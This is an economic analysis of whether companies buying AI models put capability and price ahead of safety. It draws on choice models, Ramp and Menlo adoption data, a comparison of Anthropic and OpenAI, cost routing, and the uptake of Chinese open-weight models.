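Analysts can just as easily disagree about what the purchase means. One compares A with B, sees that the company paid twice as much for a more capable model that scored 20 points lower on safety, and concludes that the company put capability ahead of safety. Another compares A with C and sees that the company paid an extra $20,000 for a model worth only $5,000 more, apparently to gain 30 points of safety. This analyst concludes that safety mattered more than price. Both have described the purchase correctly. Many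 claims about what AI buyers want rest on a comparison with one rival, and comparing with a different rival could have supported the opposite claim.

The purchase does give a range. If the buyer makes trade-offs and values each point at v dollars, it prefers A to B when 80,000 + 70v is more than 65,000 + 90v, which means v is below $750. It prefers A to C when 80,000 + 70v is more than 95,000 + 40v, which means v is above $500. This buyer therefore chooses A if v is between $500 and $750, C if v is lower and B if v is higher. If the buyer instead uses a threshold, choosing A shows that its minimum is above 40 and no higher than 70.

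Now C's developer releases a better model, which is worth $20,000 more to the buyer at the same price. The threshold buyer stays with A, because C still scores 40. The buyer who values a point at $600 switches to C, whose total rises to $139,000 against A's $122,000. No trade-off buyer would choose A any more, because only buyers who value a point at more than about $1,167 would prefer A to the new C, and those buyers would choose B.

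The buyer that moved to C cared about safety, though its move may suggest otherwise. Before the upgrade it was giving up $15,000 a year to avoid C, and it switched only when the price of avoiding C rose to $35,000. The buyer that stayed places no value on safety above its minimum. If B raised its score from 90 to 100, B's total would become $125,000 for the trade-off buyer in its original position, and that buyer would move from A to B. The threshold buyer's choice would not change.

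However, staying with A is weaker evidence of a threshold than it seems, because the trade-off buyer also stays if moving to C costs more than $17,000. Both inferences also assume that the buyer has the scores right. If, before the upgrade, C's sales material convinces the buyer that C scores 65, then C clears the minimum of 60 and also wins the trade-off, so both kinds of buyer choose the least safe vendor while trying to avoid it.

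In Tversky's own version, the buyer applies the cutoffs in a random order, and those with more weight are more likely to come first. Suppose the buyer has three cutoffs: a safety score of at least 60, which A and B meet; a price of at most $30,000, which B and C meet; and a worth of at least $100,000, which A and C meet. Any two of them leave one vendor. If the weights are 50% for safety, 30% for worth and 20% for price, this buyer chooses A about 51% of the time, B 33% and C 16%. Safety is its most important criterion, yet about one purchase in six goes to the least safe vendor. Tversky was describing one person in different states of mind, but a company in which different departments decide first at different times could behave much the same way. A single contract is poor evidence of such a company's priorities, and several years of contracts would be much better.

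### Putting a price on safety

With many purchases instead of one, researchers can try to estimate how much buyers value safety. The usual tool goes back to McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. In its simplest form for AI vendors, the model is

utility = a × capability + s × safety − p × price + chance

The letters a, s and p are weights that the researcher estimates from the choices. "Chance" covers everything that influenced the choice and that the researcher didn't record, such as a persuasive salesperson. Each buyer takes the vendor with the highest utility. Because of the chance term, the researcher can predict only probabilities. If V is a vendor's utility without the chance term, and chance follows the distribution that the model assumes, then

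probability of choosing A = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + e^V(C))

A buyer's willingness to pay for one more point of safety is the price increase that would exactly cancel the point's benefit. The extra point adds s to utility and each extra dollar subtracts p, so the most the buyer would pay for it is s/p dollars.

Suppose a = 0.05, s = 0.03 and p = 0.05, with worth and price measured in thousands of dollars. Then s/p is 0.6, so buyers are willing to pay $600 for each point of safety. Before C's upgrade, V is 6.1 for A and 5.95 for both B and C, so the model predicts that about 37% of such buyers choose A and the rest split equally between B and C. If all three weights were ten times as large, chance would matter less and 69% would choose A. Willingness to pay would still be $600 a point, because s/p measures how much buyers value safety relative to price, regardless of how consistently they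 choose.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) applied this method to AI models acting as buyers. He had 28 language models book hotels in New York, in 3,600 tasks with two or three options each. Each time a hotel appeared, he redrew its price from its listed range and slightly varied its review score. He gave every task twice, swapping the order of the options. Five models nearly always took whichever option came first, so their bookings revealed no preference about hotels. Among the 20 models with usable estimates, willingness to pay for one more point of review score ranged from $68 to $1,071 at a nightly rate of $250. The dollar amounts also depended on how he presented the options. As companies hand purchasing to AI agents, their purchases may come to reflect tendencies like these as well as the companies' own priorities.

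Kireyev could estimate the weights because he controlled the options, varying price and quality separately over thousands of choices. No one has set up the AI market this way, and the weight on safety, s, can be impossible to estimate there for two reasons.

Safety and capability may rise together. Suppose that every vendor with one more point of capability also has one more point of safety. A buyer with a = 5 and s = 0 gains 5 units of utility from a vendor one point higher on both, and so does a buyer with a = 2 and s = 3. Their choices depend only on the sum of a and s, so they choose the same vendor at every price, and purchase data can't distinguish them. If the link between safety and capability is close but not perfect, a researcher can estimate s, but only with great uncertainty. When a developer with a reputation for safety also releases the best model, as may have happened with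 Anthropic, its sales can't show whether customers were paying for safety or capability.

The vendors may also all meet the buyer's minimum. If they are equally safe, s × safety adds the same amount to each vendor's utility and cancels out of every comparison. If they differ but all score above 60, a buyer with a minimum of 60 ignores the differences, and the researcher finds that s is about zero. That estimate is correct for scores above 60, since this buyer would pay nothing to move from 70 to 90. But the buyer would still reject a score of 40, which the data cannot show because they contain no such offer, perhaps because the security officer removed those vendors before anyone asked for a quote. Purchases in a market where every remaining vendor is acceptably safe can therefore look the same as purchases in a market where nobody cares about safety.

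Carson and Czajkowski (2019) point out that the ratio becomes unreliable when the true price weight could be close to zero. With s at 0.03, a price weight of 0.05 implies $600 a point, while 0.01 implies $3,000. Some specialists dispute their statistical argument, but the risk is real for AI, because a company may hardly react to the price of a coding assistant that costs far less than the programmer who uses it.

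Researchers can also fit a threshold rule to data. Kohli and Jedidi show that elimination by aspects is a kind of logit model, like McFadden's. In it, buyers maximise utility when they pick the next aspect instead of when they pick the product. Kohli and Jedidi add that the method has rarely been used in practice. Using it also requires records of the vendors that buyers rejected, and companies seldom publish their shortlists.

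Researchers can also offer people hypothetical choices that the market doesn't. Greene's *Discrete Choice Modeling* lists this wider set of options among the benefits of adding hypothetical choices to market data. Economists long resisted the method. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) describes how the psychologist Leon Thurstone asked people in the early 1930s how they would exchange hats for shoes, and how leading economists doubted that such answers could predict purchases. Choice experiments now have a good record of forecasting demand for consumer products, but Ben-Akiva and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not match how buyers really behave. For frontier models, a choice experiment could include a highly capable but unsafe vendor and an equally capable safe one, at any price the researcher chooses.

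### What would count as overriding safety

Under a threshold rule, capability or price overrides safety when a company buys from a vendor it knows to be below its own minimum. Choosing C counts as an override, but choosing A over B does not, however much safer B is, because both clear 60. Lowering the minimum to 40 in the week C's better model comes out also counts, so the company has to write down its minimum before the purchase. Survey answers about security in general can't replace a written minimum because they don't show what would make a company reject a vendor.

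Under a trade-off rule, one purchase from a less safe vendor doesn't show that capability and price override safety, even if the buyer knew the vendor was less safe. A buyer that values safety may still choose that vendor if its model is sufficiently better or cheaper. Capability and price override safety only if the buyer values each safety point so little that the differences between actual vendors almost never change its choice. At $20 a point, for example, the 50 points between B and C would be worth $1,000, less than 1% of what C's model is worth to the buyer. Testing for this requires cases in which safety differs, buyers know it, and capability and price are about the same. Publicised safety failures come closest, because buyers learn something bad about a vendor while its models and prices stay much the same.

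## Switching to stronger models: the evidence from coding

The argument's second line is that companies buy whichever model is stronger. If so, a vendor that takes the lead in capability should gain customers quickly. The best-documented case is Anthropic, whose share of American businesses grew from small to larger than OpenAI's in about a year. Most of the revenue behind that growth came from programmers.

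### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

In April 2025, under 8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and about 32% paid OpenAI, according to VentureBeat (2026). Anthropic's share reached 19.5% in January 2026, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%. But under Ramp's revised method, OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April and Anthropic took the lead in May.

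| Month | Ramp's method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | old | under 8% | about 32% | VentureBeat |
| January 2026 | old | 19.5% | 35.9% | Ramp |
| April 2026 | old | 34.4% | 32.3% | Ramp |
| April 2026 | new (implied) | 38.5% | 39.6% | Ramp |
| May 2026 | new | 41.0% | 39.5% | Ramp |
| October 2026 | new | 44.8% | 40.6% | Kharazian |

Anthropic appears to have gained ten points between April (34.4%) and October (44.8%), but about four of those points come from the change of method. The crossing occurs under either method, though the month differs. Okta, which handles log-ins for companies' software, dates it to March.

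OpenAI's share stayed about the same over the year to April 2026, while Anthropic gained more than 26 points. From May to October, both grew.

Anthropic's lead is bigger when measured by spending. Menlo Ventures estimates that between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share of businesses' API spending (what they pay to call models from their own software) rose from 40% to 55%. OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but Ramp's records of token bills also put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The size of that lead varies a lot by week. Anthropic had 60.5% of spending to OpenAI's 35.1% in the week ending 23 October, compared with 51.3% to 44.2% four weeks earlier.

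The evidence on the largest companies is older and shows OpenAI ahead. a16z, an OpenAI investor, surveyed 100 executives for its January 2026 report and found that 78% of their companies used OpenAI's models in production, while 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI also received about 56% of the companies' spending on models. Anthropic was gaining fast in that survey, but it is unclear whether it has since passed OpenAI among multinationals.

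### Why coding is the leading explanation

Kharazian reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Frontier models accounted for 69.5% of spending. Menlo puts business spending on AI coding products at $34.0 billion, or 44% of what businesses spend on AI applications. Spending on model developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year.

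Programmers can often tell within a few days whether a new model is better, because the code it writes either passes its tests or fails them, but nobody can tell that quickly whether a vendor is less likely to leak data. If buyers respond to the differences they can observe, capability should influence spending more in coding than almost anywhere else, whatever those buyers think about safety.

The a16z survey supports this explanation even though it left out coding start-ups. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives consistently cited rapid capability gains as the reason for adopting it. Coding also accounted for much of Anthropic's growing share of their spending. a16z describes Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's most advanced models, and three-quarters of Anthropic's customers had at least one of them in production. By comparison, 46% of OpenAI's customers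 had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro in production. Many had stayed on older OpenAI models that still worked well enough.

But a new model isn't always the strongest. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) classes the Sonnet series with the relatively cheap, standard models, so some of Anthropic's customers had moved to a recent model without paying for the best.

The timing also fits. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* linked the rapid growth of business AI adoption in 2025 to a jump in model capability, and named technological gains as one of two things that could restart that growth, which had stalled in November. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that month. Menlo reports that traffic from AI agents on OpenRouter tripled in the week after the launch. By March, Anthropic's adoption share had reached 30.6%, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, up from 16.7% in December.

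Ramp doubts that performance fully explains Anthropic's success. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, an analysis of the February 2026 data, Kharazian called Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex roughly comparable. Codex was cheaper and arguably better on certain benchmarks. Yet Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time business buyers who chose between the two companies, even while a shortage of computing power led it to limit customers' usage. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become cool, helped by a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department. He cited its adoption by the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz, which is weak evidence of how companies choose vendors.

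A simpler possibility is that the products differed more than their benchmark scores did, and programmers may have noticed differences that benchmarks don't measure. But quality can't explain everything either. In the spring, Ramp noted frequent outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with Claude's results, yet Anthropic's adoption still rose by 2.5 points in May.

### What customers do when a new model comes out

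A model launch is a better test of capability's effect on demand than a yearly trend, because the product changes on a known date. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses daily token counts for 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 to compare usage before and after three launches. These were Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap, fast model from Google; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic promoted as especially good at coding; and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's new frontier model.

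Each new model's usage jumped immediately and levelled off within a few weeks, though Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing at a slower pace. When Claude 3.7 arrived, use of Claude 3.5 fell, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight models DeepSeek and Llama showed no obvious change. Neither Gemini launch visibly reduced the use of any rival. Fradkin concludes that Anthropic's customers mostly switched from one Claude model to another, and that the Gemini models expanded the market.

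The second conclusion is less certain than the first. Total usage on OpenRouter grew about fivefold in those three months, so a model whose usage stayed flat lost roughly four-fifths of its share. Someone who cancelled a ChatGPT subscription to try Gemini through OpenRouter would also look like new demand, since OpenRouter has no record of what they used before. Fradkin's method assumes that launches don't draw people to the platform, and he says this needs checking for each launch.

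His data also include a case where users favored a model that scored lower and cost more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark and cost $1.25 per million tokens. Claude 3.7 scored 60.4% without its extended reasoning and cost $3, but it was still the most used model in both of the coding apps he examined. Gemini had been available for only about two weeks, at first with usage limits, so it may have needed more time to gain users. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had strengths the benchmark didn't measure, a better fit with coding tools, or a stronger brand. He doesn't discuss safety as a reason, and token counts couldn't show whether it was one.

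Comparing two models from one vendor avoids part of this problem, because the company is the same. Customers who moved from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 probably wanted the better model, since switching didn't get them a more trustworthy developer.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. It was the strongest model on the market, but in its first month it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's customers could have used a more capable model without changing vendor, but for most of their work they decided it wasn't worth the money.

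Consumers appear to switch more readily than companies. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied AI subscriptions using card records covering 174 million American consumers. Depending on the provider, 20% to 45% of customers were still subscribed a year later, and switching rose around major model releases. The researchers estimate that consumers are highly sensitive to price and care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all.

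These results can't be applied directly to business purchases. The card records exclude enterprise accounts, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. Ramp found in January that OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4% of their business customers a month. At that rate, about 61% would remain after a year, well above any of the consumer figures. Paying for several AI services has also become less common among consumers, as each provider's product has come to do more, but more common among businesses. Consumers can also switch services in minutes, without a security officer's approval.

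### Adding a vendor without dropping one

In *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Costa (2026) argues that companies rarely replace an AI developer and usually add another instead. He cites a finding that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from an existing vendor. Over roughly the same period, the share of companies using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%.

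The figures come from different surveys of different companies, so they can't show that the same companies both stayed with their old vendor and added new ones. Costa credits the 11% and the 66% to Menlo's 2025 research on American businesses. The rise to 81% comes from a16z, which surveyed executives at some of the world's largest companies, did not choose them at random, and counted models that a company was only testing. With about 100 respondents in each survey, the increase is about 13 people.

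Payment records show that many of Ramp's customers pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026, about 79% of the businesses that paid Anthropic also paid OpenAI, and the share of all businesses paying both had doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported in May that 52% of the businesses using either company used both. If that figure describes April, combining it with the adoption shares under the old method gives an estimate of how many businesses paid only one of the two.

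| Share of businesses paying | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 20% | 9% |
| Both | 16% | 23% |
| Anthropic only | 4% | 12% |
| Neither | 60% | 56% |

In the simplest scenario that would produce this change, 7% of businesses added Anthropic while keeping OpenAI, 4% replaced OpenAI with Anthropic, and another 4% chose Anthropic as their first AI vendor. The real changes were surely more complicated, but more businesses probably added Anthropic than replaced OpenAI with it, and the share that replaced OpenAI wasn't negligible.

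The same Ramp article reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor, but many of them must have dropped a vendor other than OpenAI, or moved their work to Anthropic and kept paying OpenAI. By the estimate above, only about a third of Anthropic's customers were not paying OpenAI in April, and some of those had never bought AI before.

Companies have good reasons to keep several vendors. Costa describes Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers and originally built its product entirely on OpenAI's models. In 2025 Harvey tested other models on legal tasks and found that Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting, while OpenAI's o3 was strongest at pre-trial analysis. It now sends each task to whichever model suits that task. Harvey is clearly choosing models by capability, but it is still an OpenAI customer.

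How easily companies can switch also varies. Ramp calls the cost of switching between Codex and Claude minimal, while a16z says that switching costs are rising. Both could be right, since a programmer can try another coding agent in an afternoon, but a company that has built a customer-service system around one model has to retest the whole system if it switches.

All this makes Anthropic's growth weaker evidence of how buyers view safety. A company that buys Claude for its programmers and keeps ChatGPT for everyone else prefers Claude for coding, but it hasn't rejected either vendor as unsafe. If it requires vendors to meet a safety threshold, both have met it.

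### Safety and capability from the same vendor

Anthropic has presented itself as a safety-focused developer since its founding in 2021, and it is probably the AI vendor best known for safety. It also became the favourite of many programmers, so its growth doesn't show how much commercial value safety has, if any.

Some evidence favours capability as the explanation for Anthropic's growth. Anthropic already had its reputation for safety in early 2025, when only about one business in 25 on Ramp paid for its products. Adoption then multiplied while that reputation stayed much the same, so reputation alone can't explain the increase. Anthropic's models and coding tools, however, improved a great deal. Its reputation might still have helped once the models were good enough to compete.

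Differences between industries also suggest that companies chose Anthropic for capability rather than safety. In March 2026, according to Ramp, Anthropic led OpenAI by 63% to 54% in the information sector, which includes software companies, by 52% to 46% in finance, and by 47% to 44% in professional services. OpenAI led in every other sector, including health care. If companies were choosing Anthropic because they worried about sensitive data, health care is one of the sectors where it would be most likely to lead. Anthropic's lead in finance is less clear evidence for the capability explanation, because financial firms employ many programmers but banks also handle sensitive data.

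In a16z's survey, OpenAI dominated customer support, where a model's mistakes reach the company's own customers. If buyers chose Anthropic for safer model behaviour, we would expect them to prefer it there. But OpenAI had a head start, since many companies adopted its models for support before Anthropic was a serious rival.

Safety could still have mattered when the products were similar. If Claude Code and Codex were comparable in early 2026, something other than capability and price led most first-time buyers to the more expensive vendor. Possible reasons include trust, fashion, and advice from colleagues who already used Claude. The evidence suggests that better coding models produced most of Anthropic's growth, but how much safety contributed is unknown.

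Companies that pay both vendors could help to settle this, because they can easily change models from one task to the next. Suppose a bank's staff find OpenAI's model slightly better at summarising documents. If the bank uses it for public reports but sends customers' files to Anthropic, it is accepting slightly worse summaries in exchange for something else, probably data security. If it sends everything to OpenAI, it values slightly better summaries more than any difference in safety it perceives. We would learn more from the task logs of a few hundred such companies, with a record of which uses the security officer had forbidden, than from another year of market-share data.

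The capability explanation could also be tested if OpenAI took a clear lead in coding for six months and neither company's safety reputation changed. If capability drives the choice, most first-time buyers would then go to OpenAI. If Anthropic still won 70% of them at a higher price, capability alone would not explain their choice. Researchers would have to ask those buyers why they chose Anthropic, because habit and brand could produce the same result as trust in its safety.

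### Whose preferences the money shows

In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses, or about 850 firms at most, account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In October, the top 1% of spenders paid a median of $10,200 per employee per month for AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm.

Suppose 1,000 businesses together pay a vendor $1 million a month, divided in the same proportions. Ten of them pay $80,000 each, and the other 990 pay about $200 each. If one of the ten leaves for a better coding model, the vendor loses as much revenue as it would if nearly 400 of the small customers left because of safety concerns.

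Kharazian also describes the biggest spenders as highly correlated, and their venture investors may be part of the reason. Ramp found that a company's source of funding is a better predictor than its industry of whether it pays for AI. In March, 80% of venture-backed companies paid for AI, compared with 45% of those without venture capital or private equity backing. Kharazian thinks venture capitalists spread AI among the companies they fund through directives, group deals and a general expectation that founders will use the latest tools. Among venture-backed firms, Anthropic already led OpenAI by 66% to 59% a month before it led overall.

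A start-up with forty engineers and a deadline from its investors has unusually strong reasons to pay for capability. It may also hold less sensitive customer data than a hospital or an insurer does. A shift in spending to a better coding model is therefore good evidence of what engineers at such firms want, but poor evidence of the priorities of American businesses in general.

A vendor's income, though, depends more on the big spenders' priorities. Even if every other business in Ramp's data chose its vendor entirely on safety, those choices would determine only a fifth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from the sample. Ramp also found that the big spenders tend to use several vendors, so they can move most of their work after a model launch without cancelling a contract. But in the example, a security officer at a big spender who refuses to approve a vendor can cost that vendor $80,000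 a month, and the refusal would not appear in the adoption or spending figures.

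## Switching to cheaper models: price and Chinese open-weight models

The second line of the argument is partly that companies follow price, and in 2026 many had reason to. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said it had essentially used up its AI budget for the year in one quarter, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Most of the cheapest capable models come from Chinese developers, which many large American companies avoid for security reasons. Whether companies adopt these models anyway is therefore a good test of whether price overrides security.

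### What the cost surveys counted

According to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 18 June that bills were rising because companies had moved from chatbots to agents, which use more computing power, and because AI developers had moved from flat subscriptions to billing by the token. Executives told the newspaper that they had capped usage, instructed staff to pick the right tool for each task, or adopted older, cheaper or open models. These few interviews don't show how common each measure was.

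Five days later, the Swiss bank UBS reported that about 60% of the companies in its research had limited their AI spending in some way, mostly by capping tokens, according to Zhao (赵)'s *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. At one company, a single user had run up $35,000 in a month. The 60% includes companies that capped their staff's use of Claude, so it is not the share that switched to Chinese models, although the headline mentions the two together.

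UBS published a follow-up on 10 August, based mostly on large companies outside the technology industry. Some tracked each employee's usage and moved anyone who exceeded a quota to a weaker, slower model, according to Zhao's *瑞银企业调研*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still the main choices, and few of these companies prioritized Chinese open-weight models. Total AI spending hadn't fallen.

The largest figure comes from Cloudera, which sells data-management software. Kelly (2026) reported in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* that Cloudera found 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans this year because of token costs. According to Kelly's headline, all 89% had scaled back, but the figure also covers redesigns, which could include sending easy requests to a cheaper model from the same vendor. A company could also scale back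 its plans and still spend more than the year before.

All three sources are good evidence that companies worried about cost, but none measures how many companies changed vendors to save money or how many accepted worse security to do so.

### Routing and a worked bill

The main way to cut a bill without using AI less is routing, or sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. A company sends easy requests, such as sorting emails, to a cheap model and keeps frontier models for complex reasoning or important code. The savings can be large. Zhao gives Anthropic's prices per million tokens of output as $5 for Haiku 4.5, $25 for Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and $50 for Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that the Chinese developer Z.ai charges $0.50 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

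Suppose a company's software produces 1 billion tokens a month, of which 70% are for easy requests, 25% for moderate ones and 5% for hard ones. Leaving out the charge for input, its bill might look like this:

| Arrangement | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on Fable 5 | $35,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Haiku, Opus and Fable by difficulty | $3,500 | $6,250 | $2,500 | $12,250 |
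| The same, with GLM-5.3-Flash in place of Haiku | $350 | $6,250 | $2,500 | $9,100 |

Routing among Anthropic's own models saves $37,750 a month. Replacing Haiku with GLM, the Chinese model, saves another $3,150, about a twelfth as much. If the security officer forbids GLM, the company gives up that $3,150 a month for security. But its bill still falls by three-quarters, so an outsider looking at its accounts might conclude that it cared only about price.

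The price per token also leaves out the cost of mistakes. If an easy task takes 2,000 tokens of output, it costs 1 cent on Haiku and 5 cents on Opus. If an employee who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes to fix each mistake, one extra mistake by Haiku costs $10, and one in every 250 tasks cancels the 4-cent saving. Jon Gordner, whose start-up Comment.io is building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, told NPR he was staying with Anthropic and OpenAI because a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team then had to spend two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes.

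Most of the trading down in Ramp's data was the kind shown in the table's second row. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Ramp attributes this to price cuts and to growing use of standard American models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, rather than to Chinese models. Some companies had made a standard model the default for all staff. In one of the price cuts, OpenAI reduced the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. The company's finance chief said in Roytburg (2026), *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that this made Luna cheaper than some Chinese models.

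### How much work goes to Chinese and open-weight models

In June 2026, 5.8% of the AI-spending businesses in Ramp's data paid a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of these, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so only about one AI-spending business in 500 paid a platform but neither of those two companies. The platforms' customers spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all AI-spending businesses and 21% more than a month earlier. Ramp believes cheap models let these firms do more with AI, which fits the figures better than the idea that they were moving away from expensive models.

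However, a company that moved most of its work from Claude to DeepSeek and kept a few Claude seats would still be among the 96.4%. Ramp expects its measure to overstate the use of open-weight models, because the platforms sell closed models too. But the measure misses companies that run open-weight models on their own computers or buy them from a large cloud provider, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

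Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models, Chinese or not, account for 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If both figures cover the same work, a token from an open-weight model costs about 82% less than one from a closed model. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites a similar estimate, reported by CNBC, from an OpenRouter employee who put Chinese open models at 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones.

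A July 2026 CNBC report gives much larger figures. In the passage that Human Progress reproduces, CNBC wrote that Chinese models' share of the tokens used by US companies through OpenRouter had been above 30% every week since 8 February and had peaked at 46%. In the 12 months before that, it had averaged 11%. *Chinese AI Models* (Pritchard, 2026) omits the OpenRouter limit from its headline, "Chinese AI Models Now Run 46% of US Enterprise Traffic", though it adds that the real story is messier.

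The 46% is a token share on one platform in its peak week, and it leaves out everything companies buy elsewhere. If, for example, OpenRouter handled 5% of American companies' tokens, and Chinese models handled 46% of those but only 2% of the rest, Chinese models' share of all the tokens would be about 4%. Nobody has published the real proportions, and counting companies that run Chinese models on their own computers would raise the Chinese share.

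The 46% figure is also out of date. A commentary in Fortune (2026) put the share for American firms at a record 58% by mid-July, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 60%. Among OpenRouter's users worldwide, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

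| Source | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, June 2026 | AI-spending businesses that paid a model-serving platform | 5.8% |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | companies' spending that goes to open-weight models | 4% |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | companies' usage that goes to open-weight models | 19% |
| Human Progress, quoting CNBC | US companies' OpenRouter tokens handled by Chinese models, peak week | 46% |
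| Yicai Global, November 2026 | all OpenRouter tokens handled by Chinese models | 53% |

These figures are compatible because a small group of companies that use AI heavily, many of them probably start-ups, sends a lot of work to Chinese models and pays little for it. The 4% matters most for a vendor's revenue, but the 19% shows that many companies have found work that doesn't require an American frontier model.

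### How sensitive buyers are to price

Aubakirova and colleagues studied 100 trillion tokens of usage on OpenRouter and concluded that demand is relatively insensitive to price, which their data seem to show. When they plotted each model's total usage against its average price per million tokens, with both on logarithmic scales, the trendline was nearly flat. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, so a model at half the price of another would have about 3% to 5% more.

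The plot can't establish that, because it compares different models instead of following one model through a price change, and better models usually cost more. Claude Sonnet 4 ($1.94) and DeepSeek V3 ($0.39) both had high usage, but a buyer may well have judged Claude to be worth five times as much.

Suppose two basic models cost $0.40 and $0.50, two excellent ones cost $2.00 and $2.50, and the models in each pair are equally good. If the cheaper model in each pair gets 90% of that pair's usage, buyers are very sensitive to price. Yet a trendline through all four points would suggest that a 10% lower price brings only about 2% more usage.

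The data also come only from OpenRouter and end in November 2025, before the cost pressure of 2026. They leave out requests that customers paid for through their own accounts with a developer. Aubakirova and colleagues expect buyers to become more sensitive to price as the quality of models converges. But a low price isn't enough to attract users, since some models in their data that cost a few cents per million tokens had hardly any.

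Ramp's data for the summer of 2026 are more recent and come from businesses. Between 1 August and early September, the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 38%, to 48 cents per million, and Anthropic's fell by 22%, to 90 cents. OpenAI's share of tokens grew over the same period, according to Roytburg. But the average price also falls when customers move to a cheaper model, so it is partly a result of their choices. Anthropic remained ahead in adoption share even though its average price per token was nearly twice as high. Price seems to have influenced how companies divided their usage among models more than which vendors they paid.

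### Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, businesses in Ramp's data spent about 75% as much on Anthropic's Fable 5 as on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable was the stronger model but cost about twice as much, so businesses would have bought less than 40% as many Fable tokens as Sol tokens. Ramp concluded that it had found an upper limit on what businesses would pay for AI.

July was an unusual month for Fable, however. Anthropic had suspended the model in June after an export-control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and restored it on its own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A company that had rebuilt its software around another model during the suspension had little reason to switch back immediately, and might also have worried that the government would withdraw Fable again. Anthropic also changed Fable's price several times in July, according to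 ITHome's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report. A single figure for July therefore can't show how buyers responded to any particular price.

On 24 July Anthropic also released Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model that soon overtook Fable in business spending. Even in July, businesses spent 3.5 times as much on the older Opus 4.8 as on Fable, according to the Ramp breakdown that Willison (2026) reproduced. Some customers who found Fable too expensive therefore probably stayed with Anthropic, so their choice is not evidence of how they compare vendors on safety.

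One of the confounds involves data security. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told the Financial Times that data-retention rules imposed by the Trump administration had also held back Fable's adoption, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Presumably some companies didn't want Anthropic to keep their text, or had promised their own customers that no vendor would. Ramp's figures don't distinguish companies that turned Fable down for this reason from those that turned it down over price.

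Spending by customers of Vantage, which sells software for tracking cloud bills, shows the opposite result. Vantage's *Model index* gives Fable 28.4% of their model spending in part of August and Sol 5.7%. These figures are for a later month, and Anthropic's models dominate the list. But one group of businesses spends three-quarters as much on Fable as on Sol and the other spends about five times as much, so neither result is a safe guide to what businesses in general will pay.

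### What changes with the place of hosting

A company can send its text to DeepSeek's own service, pay an American company to run DeepSeek's model, or run the model itself. The risks differ among these options, even though the model is the same.

| Risk to the buyer | Developer's own service | US host | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer receives the buyer's text | Yes | No, if the host keeps it | No |
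| Some outside company receives the text | Yes | Yes | No |
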